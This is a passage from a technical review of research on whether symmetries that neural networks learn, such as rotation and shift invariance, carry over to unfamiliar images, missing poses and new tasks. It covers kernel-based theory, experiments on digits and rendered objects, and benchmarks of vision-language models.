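| The other kind | 0.57 (0.68) | 0.24 (0.35) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 (0.44) | 0.39 (0.50) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.35 (0.45) | 0.36 (0.49) |

The invariance carried over almost perfectly to new objects. Training with the transformation cut the sensitivity by 64% both for these and for the objects seen in training. On the other images, the average reduction was much smaller, at 16% for CIFAR-10 and random patterns and 22% for CIFAR-100. Speicher and colleagues conclude that networks preserve a medium to high degree of invariance on these images too, but the figures in brackets suggest that training with the transformation added little of it. On CIFAR-10, for example, the sensitivity of 0.37 looks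 fairly low, but it was already 0.44 without the transformation in training. The results varied widely around the averages, so invariance to some transformations probably carries over much better than to others.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement follows from the choice of measure. Suppose an untrained digit classifier gives a shoe a probability of 10% for each digit at every angle, so its invariance error is zero. After training, the network might give an upright shoe a 90% probability of being a 7 and a 10% probability of being a 2, and reverse these probabilities when the shoe is sideways. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs is then 1.76. Yet rotating the shoe might move its features only half as far as it did before training, relative to the distance between different images. Training would then appear to have destroyed the invariance if measured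 by the probabilities, but improved it if measured by the features.

Both descriptions would be correct. This example resembles what Kvinge and colleagues found within a single set of networks, and it may explain part of the rising variance that Lyle and colleagues observed on clothing. As a network learns to respond strongly to digits, it may also respond more strongly to clothing, so its outputs can vary more.

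The table groups the studies by whether their measure allows for this, by comparing the change under transformation either with the differences between images or with the size of the output:

| Study | Networks | Unfamiliar images | Scaled measure? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyle and colleagues | Fully connected | Clothing | No | Little transfer |
| Moskalev and colleagues | Fully connected | Digits mixed with clothing | No | Rapid loss |
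| Kvinge and colleagues, probabilities | Convolutional | Characters, photographs, altered digits | No | Less invariant than untrained networks |
| Kvinge and colleagues, features | Convolutional | Characters, photographs, altered digits | Yes | Mild transfer |
| Speicher and colleagues | Convolutional | New objects, patterns, photographs | Yes | Strong for new objects, weak for the rest |
| Biscione and Bowers | Convolutional | New classes, photographs of objects | Yes | Strong, except for viewpoint |
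| *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* | Two-layer | A different image collection | Yes | About as invariant as on digits |

All the studies with a scaled measure found some transfer. The 2025 result in the last row is especially informative because it comes from simple networks trained on augmented digits, like those that did badly in the first two rows. Measured by the variance of the output divided by the size of the output, these networks were about as invariant on a completely different dataset as on digits.

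Scaled measures also differ from one another. If a change in brightness doubles all the features, say from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the cosine similarity between the old and new features is 1, the maximum, although the two points are five units apart. Biscione and Bowers repeated their analysis with ordinary distance and found less invariance, although the networks trained on transformed objects still showed clearly more than the others. They argue that the choice of measure explains why an earlier study of augmented CIFAR-10 networks found little invariance. The five-way choice is even more lenient, because the features can move a long way as long as the other four candidates are farther away.

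*Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) tests invariance by training a classifier on the features of unaltered images and counting how many transformed images it labels correctly. It uses this test instead of distances between features because those distances can be large even within one class. The test is practical for someone who needs correct labels, but it can't be applied when the unfamiliar images have no correct label.

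For a deployed system, the unscaled results matter more than this discussion might suggest. If the predicted class changes when the camera tilts, that is a problem for the user even if the features moved less than they would have for a different object. The scaled results matter more to a developer who plans to reuse the features for another task.

The type of network may also contribute. In a fully connected network, each pixel has its own weights. Digits leave the edges of the frame black, so training on them doesn't teach the network to treat a pixel at the top edge and one at the side edge alike. When a shirt reaches the edges, the weights for those pixels affect the output. A convolutional network uses the same filters across the whole frame, so what it learns from strokes in the middle also affects its response near the edges. But the weak results on random patterns show that convolution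 isn't sufficient for good transfer, and the simple two-layer networks suggest that it isn't always necessary. Speicher and colleagues found similar results with other architectures.

The number of training objects explains little. Biscione and Bowers found strong transfer after training on 50 objects, while Moskalev and colleagues trained on 10,000 digits and found that the invariance soon failed. Variety might matter more than number, since digits are all thin white strokes, whereas bottles, buses and tables have many different shapes. Dulberg and Cohen's polygon experiments, in which varied training shapes helped shifts transfer to new shapes, also suggest that variety helps. But none of the studies of unfamiliar images changed the variety of the training images while keeping the network, the measure and the test images the same. Networks trained on random patterns were also nearly as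 invariant on CIFAR photographs as networks trained on photographed objects, which counts against a simple version of this idea.

Invariance depends most clearly on how much the new images differ from the training images. Moskalev and colleagues changed only the share of clothing in the image, and the invariance error rose with it. Speicher and colleagues used the same networks and the same measure throughout, and the benefit of training with the transformation fell from 64% on new objects to 16% on random patterns. This is also consistent with Azulay and Weiss's finding that one-pixel shifts were most likely to change the labels of atypical photographs.

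In networks trained on random patterns, sensitivity fell by a similar amount for new random patterns (36%) and photographed objects (31%), even though the new patterns should have been the easier case. Two random patterns have no shapes in common, so a new one may differ from the training patterns as much as a photograph does. A developer therefore can't judge from appearance alone whether an image is similar enough to the training data for the invariance to hold.

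### Reusing a network for a new task

Developers often fine-tune a trained network, which means training it further on new classes. This can remove an invariance that had carried over. Suppose a network has learned to recognise objects anywhere in the frame, and a developer fine-tunes it on images of dog breeds in which the dog is always in the centre. Training on these images does not require tolerance for other positions, and the weight changes that help the network separate the breeds may destroy it. Biscione and Bowers therefore caution that invariance in the features will not always show up in the finished classifier's accuracy. They cite their earlier experiments on shifts, in which networks were more likely to keep the invariance when the new dataset was simpler than the original one.

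Speicher and colleagues studied how much previously learned invariance helps with a new task that needs it. With little fine-tuning data for the new task, networks that had already learned the invariances it needed did better than networks that had learned others. The advantage shrank with more data, because fine-tuning became more like training from scratch.

Freezing the earlier layers and training only a new final layer preserves the invariance of the features. In such tests, networks whose original training included all the transformations in the new task, with or without several more, were almost 100% accurate. Accuracy fell quickly if the original training lacked any of the required transformations.

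An invariance can also carry over to a new task where it hurts performance. Speicher and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 pictures with small objects pasted on at random, so that it learned to ignore the objects. They then froze its features and trained a new final layer to name the objects instead. With ten kinds of object, the network was right only 15% of the time, barely better than guessing. A network trained on the same pictures without pasted objects reached 56%, because it had never learned to ignore them.

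### Failed symmetry as a sign of an unfamiliar image

Learned symmetries often fail on unfamiliar images, and *iDECODe* (2022) uses this failure to detect such images. It trains a model to respond predictably to a set of transformations, then measures how far the model's response to a new image departs from the prediction. A large departure suggests that the image is unlike the training data. The method combines several transformations because the model may respond predictably to an unfamiliar image under one transformation but is less likely to do so under many. It sets the detection threshold using familiar images, which limits the rate of false alarms.

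Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, apply the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. At each step, the model computes a score $s(x)$, which gives the direction in which to change the noisy image $x$ to make it more probable. If the training images are about equally likely in mirrored form, mirroring the noisy image should simply mirror the score. The method transforms the image, computes the score, reverses the transformation and measures the mismatch:

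$$\|g^{-1}s(gx)-s(x)\|^2$$

The method tests equivariance rather than invariance, and it needs no further training of the model. On standard image collections, it detected unfamiliar images about as well as, or better than, other recent methods for diffusion models. It also separated targets from background clutter in radar images, using a model trained on ordinary photographs.

These detectors rely on learned symmetries sometimes failing on new images, so they can miss unfamiliar images on which the symmetry holds. The same/different network of Biscione and Bowers handled rotated objects from classes absent from its training, such as guitars, so well that a check of this kind might not have flagged them.

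## Why does ordinary training fail to carry a symmetry over?

Ordinary training rewards a network for labeling the training images correctly, which it can do without learning a general rule about rotation. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2025) offers a mathematical theory of why networks fail to learn such a rule. In this theory, a network labels a new image by its similarity to individual training images. A digit turned by 90 degrees can be less similar to its upright version than to other digits, so training on the upright version may not help the network label the turned one.

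### One digit without its upright pose

Perin and Deny began by rotating every MNIST digit to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and training networks on all the images except the upright ones from one class, for example the 5s. The training data still included 5s at the other seven angles, so the gap was much smaller than in the face experiments, where some people never appeared rotated at all.

The researchers trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer, and repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class. All three networks did about as well on ordinary test images as on the training images, but were considerably less accurate on the withheld pose.

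Longer training did not improve accuracy on the missing pose. Perin and Deny continued for more than 1,000 passes through the data because some networks fit their training data early and begin to generalize only much later, which researchers call grokking.

Perin and Deny varied the number of angles from 2 to 64, and with enough angles the networks classified the missing pose correctly. But with 64 angles, the nearest 5s in the training set lean by only 5.6 degrees, so the network hardly has to extrapolate.

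### Very wide networks as similarity scores

The theory starts from kernels. A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that gives a similarity score for two inputs. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new image $x$ from its similarity to each of the $n$ training images:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

The numbers $a_i$ are set so that the formula gives the correct label for every training image. With two classes labelled +1 and -1, the sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class.

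A neural network has a kernel of its own, the neural tangent kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Here $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how much the output for $x$ changes when each weight changes slightly. The score is high if the outputs for both images depend on the same weights in the same way, so a training step that raises the output for one image also raises it for the other.

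In an ordinary network, this kernel changes as the weights change. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, each weight hardly moves during training and the kernel stays constant. Training with a squared-error loss then gives, on average over the random starting weights, the same predictions as kernel regression. The architecture fixes the similarity scores before training starts, so the training data cannot alter them.

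### The error on a missing pose

Suppose we rotate one image of a 4 and one of a 7 to $N$ angles each, label the 4s +1 and the 7s -1, and arrange the $2N$ images around a circle so that the classes alternate. If the similarity of two images depends only on how many places apart they are, then the matrix $K$ of all similarities is circulant, meaning that each row is the previous row shifted by one place.

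The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves around the circle. Multiplying $K$ by one of these waves gives the same wave, scaled by a number called its eigenvalue. The slowest wave has the same value everywhere, and the fastest alternates between +1 and -1. A wave has a large eigenvalue if images where it has the same value tend to be similar. The true labels are the fastest wave, whose eigenvalue is $\lambda_N$.

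Now remove one of the 4s. Kernel regression fills in the missing label with the value that makes $y^\top K^{-1}y$ as small as possible, where $y$ is the full list of labels. This quantity acts as a cost, and waves with large eigenvalues are cheap. Write $t$ for the true labels, $e$ for a list with a 1 at the missing image and 0 elsewhere, and $1-\varepsilon$ for the prediction, so that $y = t - \varepsilon e$. The cost is

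$$t^\top K^{-1}t - 2\varepsilon\,e^\top K^{-1}t + \varepsilon^2\,e^\top K^{-1}e$$

and it is lowest at $\varepsilon = e^\top K^{-1}t \,/\, e^\top K^{-1}e$. Since $t$ is an eigenvector, $K^{-1}t = t/\lambda_N$, and the numerator is $1/\lambda_N$. The denominator is a diagonal entry of $K^{-1}$. All the diagonal entries are equal, so each is the mean of the inverse eigenvalues, $\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle$. The error is therefore

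$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle}$$

An error of 0.4 means a prediction of 0.6, which has the right sign. An error above 1 makes the prediction negative, so the network assigns the wrong label. Perin and Deny also derive a version for every finite group, including those where the order of the transformations matters.

### Four points on a circle

The smallest example has two images per class, arranged in a circle in the order 4, 7, 4, 7. Each image has a similarity of 1 to itself, $s$ to its two neighbours, which are in the other class, and $o$ to the opposite image, which is in the same class. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are $1+2s+o$, $1-o$ (twice), and $1-2s+o$ for the alternating wave.

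| Similarity to neighbours | Similarity to opposite image | Eigenvalues | Mean inverse | Error | Prediction (true label +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 3.31 | 3.02 | -2.02, wrong |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5, 0.7, 0.7, 1.1 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.18, right |

The first row can be checked without eigenvalues. To fit the three remaining labels, kernel regression gives each 7 a weight of -2.76 and the remaining 4 a weight of 4.31. The prediction for the missing 4 is 2 × 0.6 × (-2.76) + 0.3 × 4.31 = -2.02. This is wrong because each 7 is twice as similar to the missing image as the other 4 is, and together the 7s outweigh it. With $o$ fixed at 0.3, the prediction is right only when the similarity to the neighbours is below about 0.21.

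In both rows, the training data contain the 7 in both orientations with the same label. A person might infer that turning an image does not change its label and apply this to the 4. Kernel regression cannot make that inference, because each 7 affects the prediction only through its similarity to the missing image. In the first row, the 7s cause the wrong answer.

### More poses and more distance between classes

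Perin and Deny studied the same arrangement with two circles of points in three-dimensional space, one for each class. The similarity of two points falls with their distance $d$ as the Gaussian $e^{-L^2d^2}$, where $L$ sets how quickly it falls. The error shrank when they moved the circles apart or put more points on each circle.

To see the second effect in numbers, take circles of radius 1 that are 1.27 apart, with $L=1$:

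| Points per class | Angle between neighbours of the same class | Error on one missing point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 1.04 |
| 4 | 90° | 0.90 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.18 |

The prediction goes from slightly wrong to clearly right because the missing point now has closer neighbours from its own class. The circles and the similarity formula have not changed. This matches the experiment with digits, where accuracy on the missing pose rose with the number of angles. For very wide ensembles trained on part of a group, a bound in *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) also depends on how far each transformation is from the nearest trained one.

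An untransformed class lacks most of its poses. The theory has a formula for several missing points, but it requires solving a system of equations and is harder to interpret than the formula for one. In the example with four points per class, the prediction with one point missing is 0.10, which is right. If the class keeps only one of its four points, the predictions for the other three are -0.03, -0.03 and -0.16, all wrong, even though the other class is still complete.

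The theory may also help explain why blur transferred between faces better than rotation did, because a blurred face stays fairly similar to the original. But blurring has no exact inverse, so it does not form a group and the formula does not strictly cover it.

These results concern training sets that lack some poses, not full augmentation of every class. In *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, King, Mixon and colleagues (2026) still cite the theory when they discuss the difficulties of augmentation. Gerken and Kessel used the same infinite-width limit to prove a positive result about ensembles trained with full augmentation.

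### From circles to handwritten digits

For real digits, the full similarity matrix is not circulant. In a fully connected network, the similarity of two rotated copies of the same 4 depends only on the angle between them, apart from small effects of the pixel grid. But a 4 at 45 degrees is generally not equally similar to 7s rotated equally far from it in either direction.

Perin and Deny made the matrix of similarities between images circulant by averaging all the similarities between images the same number of places apart. They concede that nothing justifies this step in advance, and they tested it by comparing the resulting error formula with exact kernel regression. For pairs of digits at eight angles, the formula tracked the exact error well, for networks with one hidden layer and with five. It also tracked the errors of trained networks of ordinary width, though less closely.

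In these fully connected networks, both parts of the formula correspond roughly to distances between images. The eigenvalue $\lambda_N$ rises with the distance between the average rotated 4 and the average rotated 7, and the mean inverse eigenvalue rises as the orbits become more compact. A perfectly round 0 looks the same at every angle, so its orbit is a single point and leaving a pose out of training has no effect. At the other extreme, the rotated copies of a picture with one bright pixel away from the centre do not overlap at all. Most digits fall between these two extremes.

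The researchers then moved closer to their original experiment by using 13 images per class, since more would have required too much computation for the exact calculation. They applied the formula to every pair of images from different classes and averaged the results. The average still correlated with the exact error but no longer gave its size correctly. For all ten digits, they compared the incomplete class with each of the others in turn. The accuracy predicted this way rose gradually with the number of angles, much like that of a trained network with two hidden layers. Neither showed a sudden jump, which would have suggested that the network had discovered the symmetry.

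Neural networks are known to tend towards simple solutions, but Perin and Deny argue that this need not lead them to ignore rotation, even though ignoring it is simple. They say that studies of this tendency usually equate simplicity with smoothness, meaning that similar inputs get similar outputs. An upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4, so a smooth function could label it a 6, and a stronger tendency towards smoothness would not correct the mistake.

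### Convolutional networks with and without pooling

The formula also covers architectures that have the right symmetry built in. Perin and Deny considered convolutional networks that end with global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over all positions. If such a network does not subsample and the shifts are cyclic, it computes the same features for every shifted copy of an image, so all the copies have identical similarity scores.

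The four-point example shows why this fixes the prediction. If the similarity to the neighbours stays at 0.6, which gave the wrong answer before, but the similarity between the two images of the same class rises from 0.3 to 0.99, the eigenvalues become 3.19, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.79. The two eigenvalues of 0.01 have inverses of 100, so the mean inverse is 50.4 and the error is only 0.03. As the same-class similarity approaches 1, the error approaches 0.

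A convolutional network whose last layer is fully connected has no such guarantee, because that layer gives each position its own weights. In Perin and Deny's tests on shifted digits, this type of network generalized poorly to a missing position, while the network with pooling made no errors beyond numerical rounding.

The network with pooling had surprisingly small, though nonzero, errors on missing rotations. Pooling over positions does not make a network invariant to rotation, so the theory does not guarantee small errors. The formula also fitted worse for this network than for the other architectures, probably because averaging the similarities distorted the kernel too much.

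Perin and Deny have no full explanation for this success. They speculate that rotated copies of a digit share small local patterns, which pooling compares regardless of position. A version of the network with non-overlapping filters misclassified some pairs, so the details of the architecture matter. This gap in the theory is important because common photograph classifiers such as ResNet-50 also end with global average pooling, while the theory's predictions are clearest for simpler networks.

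### Networks whose features change

A more basic limitation is that the theory assumes a fixed kernel. Perin and Deny acknowledge that the kernel of an ordinary network changes rapidly during the first few passes through the data. They found that trained networks still behaved much as the theory predicted, but they tested only small networks on digits. They do not rule out that networks whose features change more could learn a symmetry in some cases.

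This does seem to happen in modular addition, where numbers wrap around after reaching a limit $p$, as hours do on a clock, so 7 + 8 = 3 when $p = 12$. The answer stays the same if one number goes up by 1 and the other goes down by 1, or if the two numbers swap places. A network that learned these symmetries could work out many sums from a few.

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that a network with a fixed kernel cannot learn addition modulo $p$ efficiently if the kernel treats the numbers as interchangeable symbols with no built-in order. To generalize well, such a network must train on at least a constant fraction of all possible sums, however large $p$ is.

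They also proved that two-layer networks that fit the training data with suitably small weights need a share that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/p^{1/3}$, so it halves when $p$ is eight times as large. In their experiments, the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed a great deal. This is consistent with the delayed generalization of grokking, which Perin and Deny looked for on digits and did not find.

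*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) uses a kernel method that updates its similarity scores. The method fits the training data, measures which combinations of inputs the output depends on most, gives those combinations more influence on the similarity score, and repeats. With $p = 61$ there are 3,721 possible sums. After training on a random half of them, the method predicted all the others correctly, and its learned features matched the symmetries of addition.

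The same method failed completely on some larger training sets. When the researchers withheld only the 61 doubles (1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on), its accuracy on the doubles was 0%. When they also withheld one other randomly chosen sum, accuracy on the withheld sums rose to 98%.

Their explanation is that, without the doubles, every sum in the training set also appeared in reverse, as with 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. The features then captured only the swap. Swapping the numbers in a double gives the same double, so the swap doesn't connect it to any sum in the training set. Removing one sum left its reverse unmatched and broke the pattern. Removing one was not always enough, and another version of the kernel needed 200 extra sums withheld to reach 91%.

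In another test, with $p = 29$, the researchers started the method with features for the swap alone and trained it on a random half of the sums. It answered a new sum correctly exactly when the training set contained the same sum with its two numbers swapped, so the learned symmetry covered only the orbits of the training examples.

These results show that changing features can overcome the limit on fixed kernels, but not that image classifiers do so. Symmetries connect any two sums that have the same answer, whereas no rotation turns one person's handwritten 4 into another's. Tomàs and colleagues also studied a kernel method rather than a neural network, and they supported their account of the failures with experiments but did not prove it.

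### Adding the missing rule

If ordinary networks fail because they have no mechanism for a symmetry, adding one should help. Dinh and Deny (2026) tested this in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, using the digits 0 to 8 on random checkerboard backgrounds. They trained on rotations of -72, -36, 0, 36 and 72 degrees and tested on all ten multiples of 36 degrees.

The network turns each image into 70 numbers and learns a matrix that represents a rotation by 36 degrees. During training, the program is given the number of 36-degree steps each image was turned, and it applies the inverse of the matrix that many times before classifying. A penalty pushes the results for two rotated versions of the same digit towards each other. For a test image, the program tries every number of steps and uses the one whose result is closest to a stored set of examples.

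With the learned matrix, the network was more than 85% accurate at all ten angles. An otherwise identical network without the matrix was 74 to 79% accurate at the trained angles and only 25 to 32% at the others. Applying the matrix's inverse four times undoes a rotation of 144 degrees, even though no training image was turned that far. Repeating the matrix in this way in effect builds the chain of small rotations into the network.

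The comparison supports Perin and Deny's diagnosis, but the network with the matrix also received the angle of each training image, which the plain network did not. Dinh and Deny add that no theory yet establishes how reliably a learned matrix works beyond the trained angles. When they used the same method for shifts, accuracy with the learned matrix was about 92 to 94% at the trained horizontal shifts and fell to 72% at the largest one.

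## Do larger models and datasets remove the limit?

Larger models and datasets reduce the limit considerably, but the evidence so far does not show that they remove it. The best models lose little accuracy when a familiar object appears in an unusual pose. But their developers publish little about the training data, so it is unclear whether these models have learned a general rule about rotation or have only trained on more orientations.

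### Where ImageNet models get their invariance

Photographs already contain some of the variation that augmentation supplies. They show dogs, for example, at many positions and in many kinds of light. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, tried to separate the two sources of variation. They compared untrained versions of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with versions trained on ImageNet, both with and without the standard augmentation of random crops and mirror images. They measured invariance by the cosine similarity of features in the second-to-last layer, adjusted for the similarity between different images much as Biscione and Bowers did.

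Training made the networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness, and most of this gain came from the photographs themselves. Augmentation added a little invariance to shifts and hardly any to enlargement. But training lowered invariance to rotation and shear. Architecture mattered little, although the transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the convolutional network.

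Augmentation had a clearer effect on accuracy, and shifts accounted for most of it:

| Training images for ResNet-18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Centred crop of fixed size (no augmentation) | 63.5% |
| Centred crop of random size | 67.8% |
| Crop of fixed size at a random position | 67.9% |
| Shift of up to 30%, then a centred crop of fixed size | 69.1% |
| Crop of random size at a random position (standard) | 70.1% |

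Bouchacourt and colleagues also looked for the transformations that best explain how photographs of one class differ, by transforming one photograph of a pair and checking whether its features moved closer to those of the other. Changes in appearance ranked first for 78% of the best matches, and rotation ranked first for fabrics such as velvet and wool, which have no natural upright direction. Training had mostly increased invariance to the highly ranked transformations, so the networks had become tolerant of the changes that their training photographs contained.

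This study's augmentation did not include rotation, so it doesn't show whether rotating the training images would have helped. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with rotations of up to 15 degrees, small shifts and small changes in size, and tested it on the same range of transformations. The deepest layer's score rose from about 0.28 to 0.41, on a scale where 1 is exact invariance. Augmentation may therefore add the most invariance for the kinds of variation that are least common in the original photographs.

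### Objects in unusual poses

If invariance comes from variation in the data, larger collections of photographs should produce more invariance. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks whose training sets ranged from about one million to 3.6 billion images. They chose 17 objects, such as a fire engine and a forklift, that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when nearly upright. They then rendered each object as it turned through a full circle about several axes.

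Every network did worse on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points (29.5 on average). Neither the architecture nor the type of training made much difference, but the amount of data did. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, had trained on 300 million images. It also had to be large to benefit from them, since a version with about a seventh as many weights, trained on the same images, did no better than many networks trained on much smaller datasets.

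Training on more images did not always improve results. SWAG, a group of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs, did not beat Noisy Student. This may be because Noisy Student's augmentation included rotations and shears, while SWAG's included only crops and flips.

Training on rotated pictures did not make Noisy Student fully invariant to rotated objects. It was very robust when the researchers rotated the whole picture, as its augmentation had. It was less robust when they rotated only the object and left the background upright, even though the object still turned in the image plane, as it does in a rotated picture. Its accuracy fell further when the object turned in depth.

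Changes in size made the problem worse. When Abbas and Deny rotated the objects about all three axes and also shrank them, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points, and the best network was right 75% of the time. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy on rotated objects by the accuracy on shrunken ones predicted the result. A network that is right 90% of the time on rotated objects and 80% on shrunken ones would be right about 72% of the time on objects that are both. A large dataset can contain many small objects and many tilted ones but few that are both.

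The losses were smaller on videos of real objects, filmed by people walking around them. Accuracy averaged 5.2 percentage points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and four networks trained on very large datasets showed almost no loss. But these videos cover fewer unusual poses than the rendered images, since people walking around a chair don't film it upside down.

### Size, background and lighting

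Ibrahim and colleagues adapted eleven pretrained models to rendered objects that mostly appeared in one standard setting. They either trained only a new final layer or fine-tuned the whole network. They then changed one property at a time, using objects that were absent from training. The table shows the average loss in percentage points:

| Property changed | New final layer only | Whole network fine-tuned |
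|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Colour of the light | 2.1 | 3.2 |

The researchers suggest that position and light colour cause little trouble because shifting or recolouring a photograph imitates them well. Edits like these don't imitate a change of pose. Pretraining on 14 million photographs instead of 1.2 million reduced the losses, but versions of CLIP that the researchers tested without adaptation, including one trained on two billion images, had losses comparable to those in the table.

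The small loss for light colour is an average, which can hide failures. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) looked for such failures in networks whose training range they knew exactly. They rendered about 500,000 images with camera positions and lighting drawn evenly from fixed ranges. They then started from a correctly classified image and searched for failures by slightly changing the camera or the lighting within those ranges.

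It found an error for 71% of the images by moving the camera, with an average change in position of only 1.83%. Changing the lighting by an average of 6.52% produced an error for 42%. The data covered the whole range evenly, with a thousand images of each object, but the networks still were not invariant within it. This agrees with what Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations and shifts. These networks already made many errors (a ResNet classified about 75% of new renderings correctly), but the researchers also report that CLIP makes errors of this kind on images close to ImageNet photographs.

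An experiment on artificial data with two easily separable classes suggests how much data might be necessary. With enough examples, Madan and colleagues could no longer find errors near most test points. But when they raised the number of input dimensions from 20 to 100, the networks needed almost 100 times as many examples. With 500 dimensions, ten million examples were not enough. Even with enough examples, when they retrained one robust network from different starting weights, they again found errors near 99% of the points.

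### People and vision-language models

Vision-language models accept images and text together and answer in words. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared several of them with people and ordinary image classifiers in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. Each participant or model chose between two names for a rendered object, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

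| Participant or model | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, image shown for 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The researchers picked nearly half of the rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, which put networks at a disadvantage. On the rest, the best of the five classifiers was 82% accurate, still well below human accuracy.

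Gemini recognized objects in unusual poses nearly as well as people did, so large networks don't always do poorly at this. Ollikka and colleagues can't say why it did so well. It may have processed both names before answering, as people can, or it may have trained on more rotated objects. The 3D models in the test were available online, so Gemini may even have trained on some of them.

With 40 milliseconds of viewing time, people recognised rotated objects about as accurately as the classifiers did, and with 150 milliseconds their accuracy was 88.4%. People apparently recognise many unusual poses through additional processing rather than through an immediate response that is the same at every angle. A general ability to recognise rotated objects might involve similar processing.

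### Rotated and rescaled images in 2026

Current models have improved greatly at spatial tasks. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested GPT-6 Astra and five other leading systems on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. Astra scored 96.0 on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, compared with 95.8 for people. On reasoning about three-dimensional scenes and multiple views, Astra scored 89.6, compared with 94.1 for people and 77.2 for the next-best system.

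Extra computation may explain part of this. Higher reasoning effort improved Astra's two-dimensional spatial reasoning, although across the tasks it cost up to 13 times as much as low effort. A model that works out an object's orientation before naming it could succeed without invariant features. The benchmarks do not include Abbas and Deny's object-pose test, and the averages don't isolate rotated or rescaled images, so they cannot show how far Astra's invariance extends.

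A more direct test gave less favourable results, though it used somewhat older models. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed six models pairs of images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. They rotated pictures by quarter turns and written characters by 10 to 90 degrees. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Images | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B |
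|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.5% | 92.7% | 64.6% |
| Sketches of objects | 92.3% | 86.5% | 52.8% |
| Printed Latin letters | 74.3% | 89.3% | 65.8% |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 75.6% | 76.9% | 56.6% |

The models usually erred by rejecting true rotated copies. They could compare unfamiliar characters when neither was rotated. GPT-5.2, for example, was 98.8% accurate at judging whether two unrotated characters were the same.

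Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising familiar objects instead of reasoning about shape. The results for changes in size support this conclusion. All six models were over 95% accurate at matching Latin letters with smaller copies, but only 74 to 83% on the 50 scripts. Some copies were a tenth of the original size, though, which may have removed detail from complicated characters. The rotation results fit the conclusion less well, because GPT-5.2 did no better on printed Latin letters than on the mixture of scripts.

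Part of the failure may also come from how the models interpret the question. When given two worked examples, GPT-5.2 accepted 85% of the true rotated copies of Malayalam characters, up from 34%, while its accuracy at rejecting false copies fell by only two percentage points. Gemini did not improve on these characters, and several other models began to accept many false copies.

The same study reports that all the models named the objects in the pictures almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of invariance, because each prompt contained the original picture as well as the rotated one, and the models could have named the objects from the original alone.

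Other rotation tests measure abilities that invariance would not provide, so errors on them can't be read as failures of invariance. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify if a photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which was difficult for the leading models of the time. A model with exactly invariant output would give the same answer for all four versions, so it would be right only 25% of the time. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests whether models can predict how an image will look after a rotation. They often failed, and not simply because they couldn't recognise rotated images. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), accuracy on a mental-rotation task with 90-degree turns ranged from 3.5% for GLM to 40.1% for Claude. These scores show that spatial ability still varies widely between tasks and models.

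A model that changes its answer when a picture is rotated is not always wrong, because a cup that was to the left of a plate may now be above it. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) therefore compares geometric changes, such as shifts and 30-degree rotations, with changes to pixel values that move nothing. The pixel changes altered the models' answers at comparable rates, so changes in spatial relations cannot account for all the instability.

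### A general rule or wider coverage?

If a new model recognises upside-down forklifts that an older one missed, it may have learned how turning an object changes its image and applied this to forklifts, or its training data may have included upside-down forklifts. In the first case, it should also recognise an upside-down object that appeared only upright in its training data, but in the second it may fail to.

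The earlier experiments with untransformed classes and missing poses could separate these explanations because the researchers knew the class and pose of every training image. Researchers could measure the effect of scale by repeating such a test with more and more images, while always leaving out upside-down forklifts. If the loss of accuracy on upside-down forklifts shrank, the extra images would have taught the model something about rotation that it could apply to them.

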